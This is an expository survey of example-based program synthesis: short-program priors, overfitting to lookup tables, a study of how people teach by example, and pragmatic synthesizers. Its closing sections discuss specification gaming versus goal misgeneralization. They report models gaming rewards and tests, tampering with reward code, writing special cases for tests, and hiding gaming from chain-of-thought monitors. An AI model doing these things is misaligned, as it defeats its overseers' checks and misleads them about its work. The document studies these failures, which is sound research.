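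Another approach gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. Ellis and Gulwani cite Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work as an early source for judging programs by their structure. Solomonoff gave a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit program. The learner discards the programs that do not fit the examples, and the rest keep their relative weights. To predict a new output, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that produce that output. Nobody can compute this exactly for a general-purpose language, but synthesizers can use similar priors over small languages.

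A learned ranking can work in the same way. If training assigns each building block a probability, a program's probability is the product of these, and its length in bits is the negative logarithm of that product. Blocks that people often need add few bits, and rare ones add many. The synthesizer still picks the shortest program, but it measures length using probabilities learned from past tasks.

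The principle of *minimum description length* extends this to programs that do not fit every example. The learner minimizes

L(H) + L(E | H)

where L(H) is the length of the program and L(E | H) is the length of whatever else someone would need to reconstruct the examples from it. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) gives a small case with four examples. One set of rules fits all four and has size seven, while another fits three and has size three. Its scoring rule subtracts the size from the number of examples that fit, which gives 4 − 7 = −3 for the first and 3 − 3 = 0 for the second. The smaller set wins, although it gets one example wrong. This is useful when some examples contain errors, as they often do in scientific data.

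### When the shorter program is wrong

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the designer of the list language above removes "sort" and adds tools for recursion: "rest", which drops the first element of a list, a test for lists with one element, an if-then-else, and a way for the program to call itself. The intended program now has to compare the first element with the largest number in the rest of the list, which takes 11 blocks instead of the three in last(sort(x)).

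Given [3,1,2] → 3 and [1,5] → 5, a search by size in the new language returns larger(first(x), last(x)), which has five blocks. If the user adds [2,7,4] → 7, the search returns a six-block program that takes the larger of the first two elements. This program is also wrong, since it returns 2 instead of 6 on [1,2,6]. In the original language, two examples were enough for the search to find the right program.

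There is a limit to how much the choice of general-purpose language matters. A program written in one language can run in another through an interpreter, so its shortest version in the second language is longer by at most the length of the interpreter. This difference becomes unimportant with a lot of data. But an interpreter is far longer than any of the programs discussed here, so the limit doesn't help when there are only two or three examples.

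Even within one language, the shorter program may not be what the user meant. *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (Gulwani, Pathak and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "06/08/2010 and 08/05/2010" → "August 5, 2010". A short program takes the text between positions 15 and 25 and reformats it. FlashFill's much longer program looks for the date after the word "and", so it also works when the dates appear elsewhere in a sentence. The paper's goal is shorter and faster programs, but its method considers length only after FlashFill has found the intended program. It runs that program on many more inputs, then searches for a short program that matches all the outputs.

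Hocquette and Cropper tested the preference for small programs on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains. They compared learners that minimized only training errors with learners that also broke ties by choosing the smaller program. The tie-break lowered accuracy by 4 percent on tasks about drugs for Alzheimer's disease and raised it by 1 percent on Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule. Across their comparisons, minimizing size made a statistically significant difference on artificial datasets but not on real-world ones. Hocquette and Cropper suggest that designers of artificial tasks often build them around simple rules, which suits a learner that prefers simple programs.

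### When a table is shorter than the rule

The same preference can favour a lookup answer, as the following illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose it takes b bits to store one example in a table and K bits to write the intended rule. A table of m examples then costs about m·b bits, while the rule costs K bits however many examples there are. The table is shorter when

K > m·b

Let b = 12 and K = 30. Suppose also that a simple wrong rule, such as "return the first element", costs 8 bits, and that the learner can patch it by storing each example it gets wrong, at 12 bits apiece. For the examples [3,1,2] → 3, [1,5] → 5 and [2,7,4] → 7, the costs in bits are:

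| Examples | Table | "First element" with patches | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| 2 | 24 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 36 | 32 | 30 |

With two examples, the learner prefers the table to the intended rule, but a third example reverses that preference. With two examples, it prefers the patched rule to both, even though the patched rule fits one of the examples only by storing its answer.

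A longer rule needs more examples before it becomes shorter than the table. If K were 120, the table would be shorter for up to nine examples. The table also grows more slowly when the answers are yes or no, because they take so little space. If each answer takes a single bit, a 30-bit rule is longer than the table until there are 30 examples. So when the rule is long and the examples are few, a learner that minimizes length will choose a lookup table, unless its language cannot express one.

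Hocquette and Cropper's results show a similar effect. Their description-length measure adds the size of the rules to the number of examples the rules get wrong. A learner can therefore always return no rules and score one unit for each positive example, which amounts to leaving the examples as a list. In a dataset about a university department, the best rules that another learner found had size five and covered five positive examples, but also two negative ones. Including these rules would have added seven units to the score and removed only five, so the learner that minimized description length left them out. This learner was significantly less accurate than the others with fewer than ten positive examples, but the most accurate with more than 100.

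### Keeping tables out of the language

In *On the Importance of Common Sense in Program Synthesis*, Peleg shows what can happen when nothing rules out a lookup table. A user wants a test for prime numbers and supplies two examples, 5 → true and 4 → false. A programmer might first write "x is odd", which is wrong but at least general. A synthesizer returns "x equals 5". Peleg calls a language unbiased if it can describe any subset of the examples, and warns that the less biased the language, the more the result will overfit.

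Designers of classical systems therefore left out the parts from which a synthesizer could build a table, such as tests for a particular input. Gulwani, Pathak and colleagues present a simplified version of FlashFill's language that can join constants and pieces of the input but has no conditions, so its programs can memorize one output but not two different ones. In the train task, a language whose rules cannot name particular trains cannot express "train 0 goes east".

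Some useful programs need conditions, so other systems allow conditions but restrict them. *Test-Driven Synthesis* (Perelman, Gulwani and colleagues, 2014) describes a synthesizer that takes its examples one at a time and modifies its program when an example fails. The limit on branches starts at the number in the current program and rises by one after each failed search until a search succeeds. The synthesizer therefore reaches a program with a separate branch for each example only after searches with fewer branches have failed.

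Sometimes the user wants a lookup table. Perelman and colleagues describe a program for reformatting bibliographies, which must expand "PLDI 2012" into the conference's full name, place and date. No rule could derive these from the abbreviation. The user declares this one function as a "lookup", and the synthesizer stores the examples given for it, while the other functions still have to compute their results.

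Restricting the language can exclude the program the user wants. Without conditions, a program cannot treat titles differently from names, and if it cannot refer to particular objects, it cannot express a rule that really is about one of them. The designer also has to know the domain in advance. Peleg reports that a ranking for JARVIS, a tool that generalizes software tests, suited numerical libraries but had to be redone for geometry.

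These restrictions also don't prevent short rules that are wrong. The six-block list language cannot store answers, but the synthesizer still returned "first element" for [3,1,2] → 3. The user still has to provide an example that rules this program out, or the synthesizer has to request one.

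## Do people give examples that convey what they mean?

A user who teaches by example has to supply examples that rule out the wrong programs. Hocquette and colleagues tested whether people do this without help and found that they often don't. This may be partly because people tend to choose examples for a listener who will wonder why they picked them, whereas an ordinary synthesizer only checks which programs fit. Several researchers have therefore built synthesizers that take the user's choice of examples into account.

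### An experiment with 39 teachers

Hocquette and colleagues recruited 39 people, 25 with a background in computer science and 14 without. For each of six list tasks, participants could write up to ten examples, using numbers from 0 to 100. The researchers asked them to give as few as they thought necessary "to teach the concept to a computer". The participants did not know that a program synthesizer would receive the examples, and they got no feedback.

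For comparison, a researcher who knew how the synthesizers worked wrote an expert set of examples for each task, and the team generated random sets. They gave all the sets to five systems. Three were inductive logic programming systems, including Popper. The others were HL, which models how people learn list functions, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a small language model for code with 16 billion parameters. The team tested each learned program on 2,000 new cases, where the default accuracy was 50 percent, and counted only the best of the five systems for each set. This scoring favours the participants, because a real user has one synthesizer and, even with five, could not tell which program was best.

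The expert's examples led to 100 percent accuracy on every task. The participants' average results were lower on nearly all of them:

| Task | No computer science | Computer science | No computer science, errors removed | Computer science, errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last element | 89% | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| Length | 100% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Append a number | 95% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
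| Largest element | 96% | 79% | 96% | 79% |
| Drop the first k elements | 92% | 66% | 99% | 69% |
| Is the list sorted? | 85% | 74% | 84% | 74% |

Most sets of examples led to either a perfect program or one at the 50 percent default, so an average of 79 percent does not describe a typical program. "Sorted" was especially hard to teach. Only 3 of the 25 computer scientists and none of the other 14 participants reached 100 percent.

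In 11 sets, the participant made the same error in every example, usually because they were teaching a different task, such as keeping the first k elements instead of dropping them. Another four sets had a single wrong example, such as one that gave 59 as the largest number in a list containing 68. As the table shows, removing the errors helped with two tasks but did not close the gap.

The computer scientists did no better than the others. With the errors removed, they did significantly worse at teaching "drop the first k elements". The expert may have succeeded by knowing the learning algorithms, but one expert is too few to confirm this.

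Participants also gave more examples than the expert, about 6.7 for "largest element" compared with three. The expert's three lists had 0, 12 and 14 elements, while at least three quarters of the participants' lists had fewer than seven.

Random examples did at least as well as human ones. When the systems saw only the first two examples, random lists of up to 100 numbers led to significantly better programs than either group's examples. With all ten, the only significant difference was that random lists similar in length to the participants' own did better than the computer scientists' examples, so length cannot fully explain the advantage. The numbers in the random lists also varied more. For "sorted", three quarters of the numbers the computer scientists wrote were below 9.

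### Why the wrong programs were simpler

One participant taught "sorted" with four examples:

- [1,2,3,4,5] → true
- [0,0,0,0,1] → true
- [5,4,3,2,1] → false
- [1,0,0,0,0] → false

A synthesizer learned a program that classifies a list as sorted if its second element is at least as large as its first. In both unsorted example lists, the second element is smaller than the first, so a program can fit the examples without checking the rest of the list. The intended program must repeat the same comparison along the whole list, which takes recursion and a stopping condition.

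Another participant gave [1,3,6,9,14,18], [1,2,3,4,5] and [0,1] as sorted lists and [3,1,12,2,7] as an unsorted one. From these examples, a synthesizer learned that a list is sorted if its first element is less than 2. This rule fits because the participant started each sorted list with 0 or 1, as people often do when counting upwards, and started the only unsorted list with 3. The rule about the first two elements also fits these examples. Adding [1,9,4] → false would have ruled out both wrong programs.

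The same reasoning explains the earlier case of "fourth element", learned from two four-element lists. A program can find the fourth element by dropping the first element three times and returning the first that remains. Each further position adds a step. The program for "last element" has to keep dropping elements until one is left, so it needs recursion, but its size is the same for every list. For four-element lists, the fixed-position program is shorter.

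The expert taught "last element" with one list of six elements. "Sixth element" also fits that list, but the synthesizer returned the right program because it ranks shorter programs first, and the recursive program for "last element" is shorter. A spreadsheet user is unlikely to know about this ranking.

All three participants gave correct sets of examples. A 2024 version of the paper by Hocquette and colleagues defines a "teaching solution" as a set of examples that at least one accurate program fits. Any correct set meets this definition, taken literally, because the intended program always fits. The experiment applies a stricter test by checking whether the program the system returns is accurate, so the result depends on how the system ranks programs as well as on the teacher.

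The study does not show that people are unable to teach, because its participants saw no output and had no instructions on what makes an example useful. A spreadsheet user can see the output on other rows and correct it. The only language model in the study was small, and a much stronger current model might recognize these familiar tasks from poor examples.

People also appear to choose examples deliberately. Ouyang's *Valid programming with pragmatic program synthesis* presents early data from people who wrote examples for text patterns. They gave 1 to 11 examples, fairly balanced between matching and non-matching strings, and often paired a string with a near miss, such as "[qwerty]" with "qwerty]". A near miss can exclude a wrong program that a random string would not. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compared models of how people select examples to teach a category. Human judgments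 were closest to strategies that picked a set of examples representative of the whole category, with or without a preference for variety.

### Taking the user's choice into account

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example of informative teaching. Someone teaching "even numbers" could show 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Both sets are correct, and drawing even numbers at random from a finite range is equally likely to produce either. But a learner who saw the first would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2".

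A learner can use this reasoning in reverse. Suppose a speaker sees three cartoon faces, one plain, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat, and refers to "the one with glasses". Most listeners pick the face with only glasses, because a speaker who meant the face with both would have mentioned the hat. Linguists call this inference *pragmatic*. Ouyang applies it to program synthesis. A literal synthesizer searches for programs that satisfy the examples, while a pragmatic one searches for programs that would have led a person to give those examples. Ouyang presents this as a way to avoid unwanted behaviour in systems that meet their formal requirements, such as a robot that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and keeps picking up and dropping the same dirt.

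Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, turned the idea into a synthesizer. Let p be a program and e an example, and suppose that all programs are equally likely at the start. The *literal listener* divides its probability evenly among the programs that fit:

L₀(p | e) = 1 / (number of programs that fit e), or 0 if p does not fit e

The model of the user, called the *pragmatic speaker*, chooses examples in proportion to how likely they are to lead the literal listener to the right program:

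S₁(e | p) = L₀(p | e) / Σ (over all examples e′) L₀(p | e′)

The *pragmatic listener* then works out which program such a speaker probably had in mind:

L₁(p | e) = S₁(e | p) / Σ (over all programs p′) S₁(e | p′)

Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, give a small case with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. There are four possible patterns:

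- A: a single 0
- B: one or more 0s, then a single 1
- C: two 0s, then one or more 1s
- D: one or more 0s, then any number of 1s, including none

The user can give one of four strings as an example. Each cell shows the literal listener's probability for a pattern, followed by the pragmatic listener's.

| Example | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.82 | – | – | 0.50, 0.18 |
| 00 | – | – | – | 1, 1 |
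| 01 | – | 0.50, 0.74 | – | 0.50, 0.26 |
| 001 | – | 0.33, 0.26 | 0.33, 0.65 | 0.33, 0.09 |

Suppose the user gives 01, which fits B and D. A user who meant B could have given 01 or 001. The literal listener assigns B a probability of 1/2 after 01 and 1/3 after 001, so the speaker picks 01 with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. A user who meant D could have given any of the four strings, including 00, which fits only D, so the speaker picks 01 with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 0.21. The pragmatic listener's probability for B is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.21) ≈ 0.74.

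In every row of the table, C comes before B and B before D wherever they fit. Pu and colleagues proved in the 2024 paper that when the user gives a single example, the pragmatic listener's order of preference is the same whichever example it is, so a fixed ranking of the programs can replace the calculation. For the four patterns the ranking is C, A, B, D. The ranking favours programs for which the speaker has few good examples, and these are often the more specific programs. Designers had written such preferences by hand or learned them from past tasks, but here they follow from the list of possible programs and examples.

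With several examples, the order can depend on which ones the user gives. The 2020 paper handles this by multiplying the probabilities of the speaker's successive choices:

S₁(e₁, e₂ | p) = S₁(e₁ | p) · S₁(e₂ | p, e₁)

Suppose a user has in mind an unbroken segment on a row of four cells and marks the second and third cells as filled. Four segments fit, and the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.25. The pragmatic listener gives the highest probability, 0.31, to the segment that covers only those two cells, because people often mark the ends of what they mean. The next highest probability is 0.28, so the advantage is small.

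### Results with users

In 2020, Pu and colleagues had 48 people teach two program synthesizers, one literal and one pragmatic, patterns of coloured symbols on a 7 × 7 grid. The patterns came from a language of 17,976 programs. Users placed symbols one at a time and saw the synthesizer's guess after each. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic synthesizer than with the literal one, and 77 percent found the pragmatic one easier to work with. Several said they showed it the corners of a pattern and let it infer the size, whereas with the literal synthesizer they had to mark empty cells as well.

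Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, tested 30 people on 350 regular expressions made from 0s and 1s. Half the participants could give only strings that matched the pattern. They succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts with the pragmatic synthesizer and 29 of 60 with the literal one. The other half could also give strings that did not match, and they almost always succeeded with both synthesizers. Across both groups, the median number of examples was two with the pragmatic synthesizer and five with the literal one.

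Five people blamed themselves when the literal synthesizer failed to guess their pattern. "I think I'm not adding very good examples," one said. All five successfully taught the same pattern to the pragmatic synthesizer.

The literal synthesizer in this study was a weak baseline because it chose at random among the patterns that fit the examples. The researchers could not use the shortest pattern instead, since "any string of 0s and 1s" is the shortest and fits every matching example. A good ranking might have achieved some of the same improvement. In the 2020 paper, Pu and colleagues used a simulated speaker as the user and found that the pragmatic listener needed 3.34 symbols on average, compared with 3.8 for a hand-written ranking.

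The exact calculation compares every program with every alternative and every possible example, so it is too slow for larger languages. In 2024, Pu and colleagues ran it in advance on simulated conversations and condensed the results into one fixed ranking. Eight people then used the ranking with 3,500 regular expressions and succeeded 94 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent with a literal synthesizer.

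In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) used a more realistic language for regular expressions, with too many programs to list. They trained one neural network to propose examples for a program and another to propose programs for examples. In each round they selected the examples that best separated the intended program from the alternatives, then trained both networks on them. Eleven people tested the synthesizers on 340 patterns. The pragmatic synthesizer, trained this way, found the intended pattern in 66 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent for one tuned on examples from people and 43 percent for a literal one trained on random examples. In one case, the user gave a 4 followed by a long run of As. The literal synthesizer returned "4, then one or more As", but the pragmatic one correctly returned "two or more", apparently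 because a user who wanted to allow one A would have shown "4A".

### When the assumption fails

A pragmatic learner can do worse than a literal one if the user did not choose the examples carefully. The participant who taught "last element" with lists of four elements illustrates the risk. Suppose the language has only two programs, "last element" and "fourth element", and the user can give one list of each length from one to six, with no repeated numbers. The four-element list fits both programs. A user who meant "last element" had five better examples, the lists of other lengths, while a user who meant "fourth element" had only two, the lists with five and six elements. The speaker therefore picks the four-element list with probability 0.5/5.5 ≈ 0.09 for "last element" and 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 for "fourth element". Given this list, the literal listener assigns each program a probability of 0.5,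 but the pragmatic listener assigns the wrong program 0.69 because it assumes the user chose the list carefully.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved a general result about this risk. A person either acts normally or tries to teach, and a learner either interprets the behaviour literally or assumes that it is teaching. If U is the payoff they share, then

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(normal, literal) ≥ U(normal, pragmatic)

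The first inequality holds because the pragmatic learner is the best response to someone who is teaching. The second holds because teaching, by definition, works at least as well with a literal learner as normal behaviour does. The third holds because the literal learner is the best response to normal behaviour. So a wrong assumption does at least as much damage when the learner is pragmatic as when it is literal.

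They then tested both learners on data from 60 people in an experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each person moved across a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or took away points, and the learner had to infer from the route which colours were safe. Some of the people knew that someone else would learn from their route. Even with these people, the pragmatic learner did slightly worse than the literal one, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70 percent of them better than the model of normal behaviour did. In simulations, this mix of people reduced the pragmatic learner's accuracy to 90 percent, which was still above the literal learner's, so it explains only part of the result.

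Conditions were more favourable in the regular-expression studies, because users saw a guess after every example and could adapt. In 2024, Pu and colleagues replayed recorded examples to the other kind of synthesizer. In the grid task, with examples that people had given to the literal synthesizer, the literal one found the right program in 64 percent of cases and the pragmatic one in 75 percent. With examples given to the pragmatic synthesizer, the literal one succeeded in 15 percent of cases and the pragmatic one in 92 percent. Those sessions had ended as soon as the pragmatic synthesizer succeeded, which left the literal one with few examples, but users had probably also learned what the pragmatic one could infer. Adaptation matters less in the regular-expression data, where the pragmatic synthesizer succeeded with 88 percent of the sets written for the literal one, and the literal one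 with 28 percent.

Careful selection may also matter less when the learner is given more than examples. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gave language models written definitions of a criterion, with and without examples, and measured how well a rule inferred from the resulting labels could reproduce those labels. No method of choosing the examples did better than arbitrary examples with the same kind of label. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) instead lets the learner pick the inputs, so the user only has to supply the outputs.

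## Is a wrongly generalized program a case of specification gaming or of goal misgeneralization?

In the study by Hocquette and colleagues, one participant tried to teach a synthesizer "return the last element" with two correct examples, both four-element lists, and it produced a program that returns the fourth element. This could count as specification gaming caused by a fault in what the user specified, because the examples were the whole specification and the program satisfied them. It could also count as goal misgeneralization, because the examples were correct but didn't distinguish the last element from the fourth, and the fault would then lie in how the synthesizer generalized. The label depends on what counts as the specification, and researchers disagree about that.

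### Two definitions

"Fourth element" meets Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, since it satisfies the literal specification but not the user's intent. Their term "task specification" covers the training environment as well as the reward. In programming by example, this would include the user's choice of inputs. Under that usage, a user who shows only four-element lists has written a poor specification, even though every output is right.

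*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the terms more narrowly, although Krakovna and three of her earlier co-authors also worked on this paper. Under its definitions, specification gaming occurs when the feedback is incorrect, so the behaviour that scores best is undesirable. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but fits several goals, and those goals call for different behaviour in a new situation. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in that situation but instead behave consistently with some other goal. When the researchers turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure to generalize but not goal misgeneralization, because nobody could attribute a goal to the agent.

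One of their experiments closely resembles programming by example. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each, a user asks for the value of an expression such as j + o − 6, and the computer asks what each unknown is before answering. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns. The model generalized correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked needless questions, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2, although the prompt had told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The ten dialogues fit that goal as well as the intended one, whereas a single dialogue with no unknowns would have fit only the intended goal.

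Another of their cases involves no neural network. A booking assistant searches for weights that reproduce the past choices of a user, Alice. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. In both training cases, the only nonstop flight was at night, and she took it although a cheaper flight with a stop was available. The weights 1, −5 and 2 also reproduce these choices, because the penalty for stops is large enough to decide them. If Alice then has to choose between a daytime nonstop flight costing 5 and a night one costing 9, her own weights give scores of −5 and −12, so she would take the daytime flight. The learned weights give 5 and 11, so the assistant books the more expensive night flight.

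This case is almost the same as program synthesis from examples. The possible weights correspond to the program language, Alice's choices to the examples, and the learned weights to a spurious program. Shah and colleagues classify this case as goal misgeneralization, which is good evidence that they would classify "fourth element" the same way.

The competence condition is harder to apply to programs. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if someone could quickly tune it to do the task. They assume that changing the booking assistant's weights counts as quick tuning, but they call this a thorny question. The program "return the fourth element" cannot find the end of a list. The synthesizer that wrote it would probably return the right program after one more example, so the synthesizer is capable by this test, though the program may not be. The condition about pursuing another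 goal excludes almost no programs, because every program perfectly computes its own function.

### Underspecification in machine learning

Underspecification is a broader machine learning term for the problem of several solutions fitting the same data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave very differently when people use them elsewhere. Held-out data does not help if it has the same gap as the training data. For example, the program "fourth element" would pass every held-out test that used a four-element list.

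A simple model of an epidemic shows how this happens. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. It is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2, but about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5 percent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, and its predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value of D.

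They found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary held-out images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

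D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from what they call a structural failure, where the training data favours the wrong model. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink, so every well-trained copy should have the same defect. When the data doesn't determine which model is right, copies tend to behave differently.

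This suggests retraining the model several times to see whether the failure varies. Variation is good evidence that the data fit more than one rule. A failure that never varies is harder to interpret, because all the copies could be biased toward the same wrong answer. For example, a deterministic synthesizer returns "fourth element" every time, although its examples fit "last element" equally well. Success can also mislead, because a model trained on an underspecified task may do well on new kinds of data by accident, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out.

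### Three cases

Comparing three cases makes the choice between the two labels clearer. The first is the program "fourth element". The second is the lookup answer "train 0 goes east", given to a user who wanted a rule about trains. The third is the CoastRunners boat, which circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race.

| Result | Satisfies the examples or rewards used in training? | Would pass the same check on new inputs? | Does what the user intended? |
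|---|---|---|---|
| "Return the fourth element" | Yes | No | No |
| "Train 0 goes east" | Yes | Only if the check never tries the answer on other trains | No |
| Circling for points | Yes | Yes | No |

If the specification is just the examples or rewards used in training, all three results are specification gaming, because they satisfy the specification without doing what the user intended.

If the specification is a checking procedure that someone could run on any input, the program and the boat are different kinds of failure. Comparing a program's output with the last element of the list is a correct check, but the user ran it on only two lists. "Fourth element" would fail that check on a list of five, so it is a case of misgeneralization. The boat is a case of specification gaming because it would keep collecting points for as long as the targets reappeared.

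If the specification is the user's intent, none of the results satisfies it. Specification gaming is then impossible by definition, because anything that satisfied the specification would also achieve the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues' definition therefore works only if the specification captures less than the user's full intent.

The lookup answer is closer to gaming than to misgeneralization. A verifier that compares only the given labels would accept a similar list for every new set of trains. The answer also doesn't cover other trains, so it shows no competent behaviour in a new situation that could be attributed to a different goal. The user asked for a rule and can see immediately that this isn't one, whereas "fourth element" looks wrong only to someone who thinks of lists with other lengths.

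### Incomplete signals and wrong signals

The checking procedure is the most useful of the three meanings because it leads to a distinction that doesn't depend on labels. Let s(f) be the score that training gives a behaviour f, and let f* be the intended behaviour. The signal is *incomplete* if f* gets the highest possible score but some unintended behaviour does too. It is *wrong* if some unintended behaviour scores higher than f*.

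The participant's two examples both fit "fourth element" and "last element", so they were an incomplete signal. The boat scored more points by circling than people did by racing, so the points were a wrong signal.

More data has opposite effects when the signal is incomplete and when it is wrong. If the examples are correct and the language can express the intended program, that program always remains a candidate, and further examples can only rule out unintended ones. With a wrong signal, more training or a better learner makes the unintended behaviour more likely, because that behaviour scores best. Program synthesis from correct examples is therefore a good model of incomplete signals but a poor one of wrong signals.

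The ranking, however, can favor the wrong program. If the score included a bonus for short programs, "fourth element" would beat "last element" on the participant's lists, and the signal would be wrong. But the user did not choose the ranking, and in a synthesizer that puts fit before length, adding one five-element list would reverse the result. Adding another racecourse with the same scoring could not have fixed the boat designers' problem.

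Incomplete signals can lead to specification gaming rather than misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' sense. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over. Stacking the blocks would also have earned the reward, but flipping was easier. Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming and observe that a designer can easily make a specification too broad by leaving out a necessary criterion.

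The Lego robot also differs from the synthesizer in that its problem was visible to anyone watching during training, when it flipped the block and got rewarded for doing so. A person checking the synthesizer's program on the user's examples could not have seen the problem, because "fourth element" gives the right output on all of them.

Misgeneralization can also occur when the training data contain some evidence against the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result, even though it had been rewarded in training for apples and never for shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which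 included periods without monsters, did not have this problem. A synthesizer that must fit every example exactly is less prone to this kind of error.

### When the examples are mistaken

Mistaken examples are a partial exception to the claim that synthesis cannot model a wrong signal. If a user supplies a wrong output, the intended program fails that example, so any program that fits every example is wrong. A synthesizer that weighs errors against program length might ignore one bad example, but it can't find the intended program when the user makes the same mistake throughout, as several of Hocquette and colleagues' participants did.

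Even so, this type of mistake is a limited model of the boat's reward. Once a program reproduces the wrong output given to the learner, the learner has nothing more to gain, whereas the boat could earn more reward by getting better at circling.

Mistakes also make real cases hard to classify. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included mostly innocuous questions, for which an informative answer was always right. That would make this goal misgeneralization. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, which would make it specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent.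 Shah and colleagues left the case unclassified.

### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, defends a version of this distinction for reinforcement learning. If an agent can earn the reward for passing unit tests by replacing the tests with code that always returns "true", the reward itself is at fault. A different problem arises when an agent plans using a learned estimate of what is valuable, and that estimate departs from the reward in unfamiliar situations. The remedies can conflict. In *Perils of Under- vs Over-Sculpting AGI Desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that restricting updates to an agent's desires could help with specification gaming but would introduce other problems, such as making the outcome depend on the order of the agent's experiences. But in an earlier post, *The Alignment Problem*, Byrnes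 doubts that the two problems are independent, since tools for understanding a network's internals would help with both.

Other researchers disagree about where the boundary lies. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows Shah and colleagues in attributing gaming to an incorrect specification and misgeneralization to an underspecified one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead treats underspecification as a common cause of misspecification, which would make "fourth element" a case of specification gaming. Both papers accept that the two failures can occur together. DeepMind's example is an experiment in which language models learned minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

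A deeper difficulty is that the classification depends on rewards nobody has given. Calling a failure misgeneralization requires assuming that the reward would have been correct in the new situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly for situations where the true goal and its substitute differ, and concedes that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those cases. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and argues that human preferences are too vague and dependent on context for any formal objective to capture them fully. If so, misgeneralization from a correct specification is an idealization for most of what people want from AI, though it is still realistic for "return the last element", where the user's intent is exact.

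The distinction also matters less if a wrong signal and an incomplete one produce the same behaviour. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained a language model, gpt-oss-20b, with a reward that conflicted with a word limit in the prompt. They repeated the training without the limit, so the reward no longer contradicted the prompt. The model gamed the reward every time in both versions, and its written reasoning was even less useful for detecting this when the limit was absent. But the experiment changed the prompt, not the reward, so it does not show that an incomplete reward is as harmful as a wrong one.

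The most direct challenge comes from *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test, such as a test expecting 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, along with a prompt encouraging it to pass the tests even by writing special cases for them. They kept only the honest solutions, checked them by hand and with another model, and trained GPT-4o-mini on them without the encouraging prompt. On new problems of the same type, the trained model wrote special cases more often than it had before. Every solution in the training data was correct, and the new problems came from the same source, so neither wrong feedback nor an unfamiliar situation seems to explain the result.

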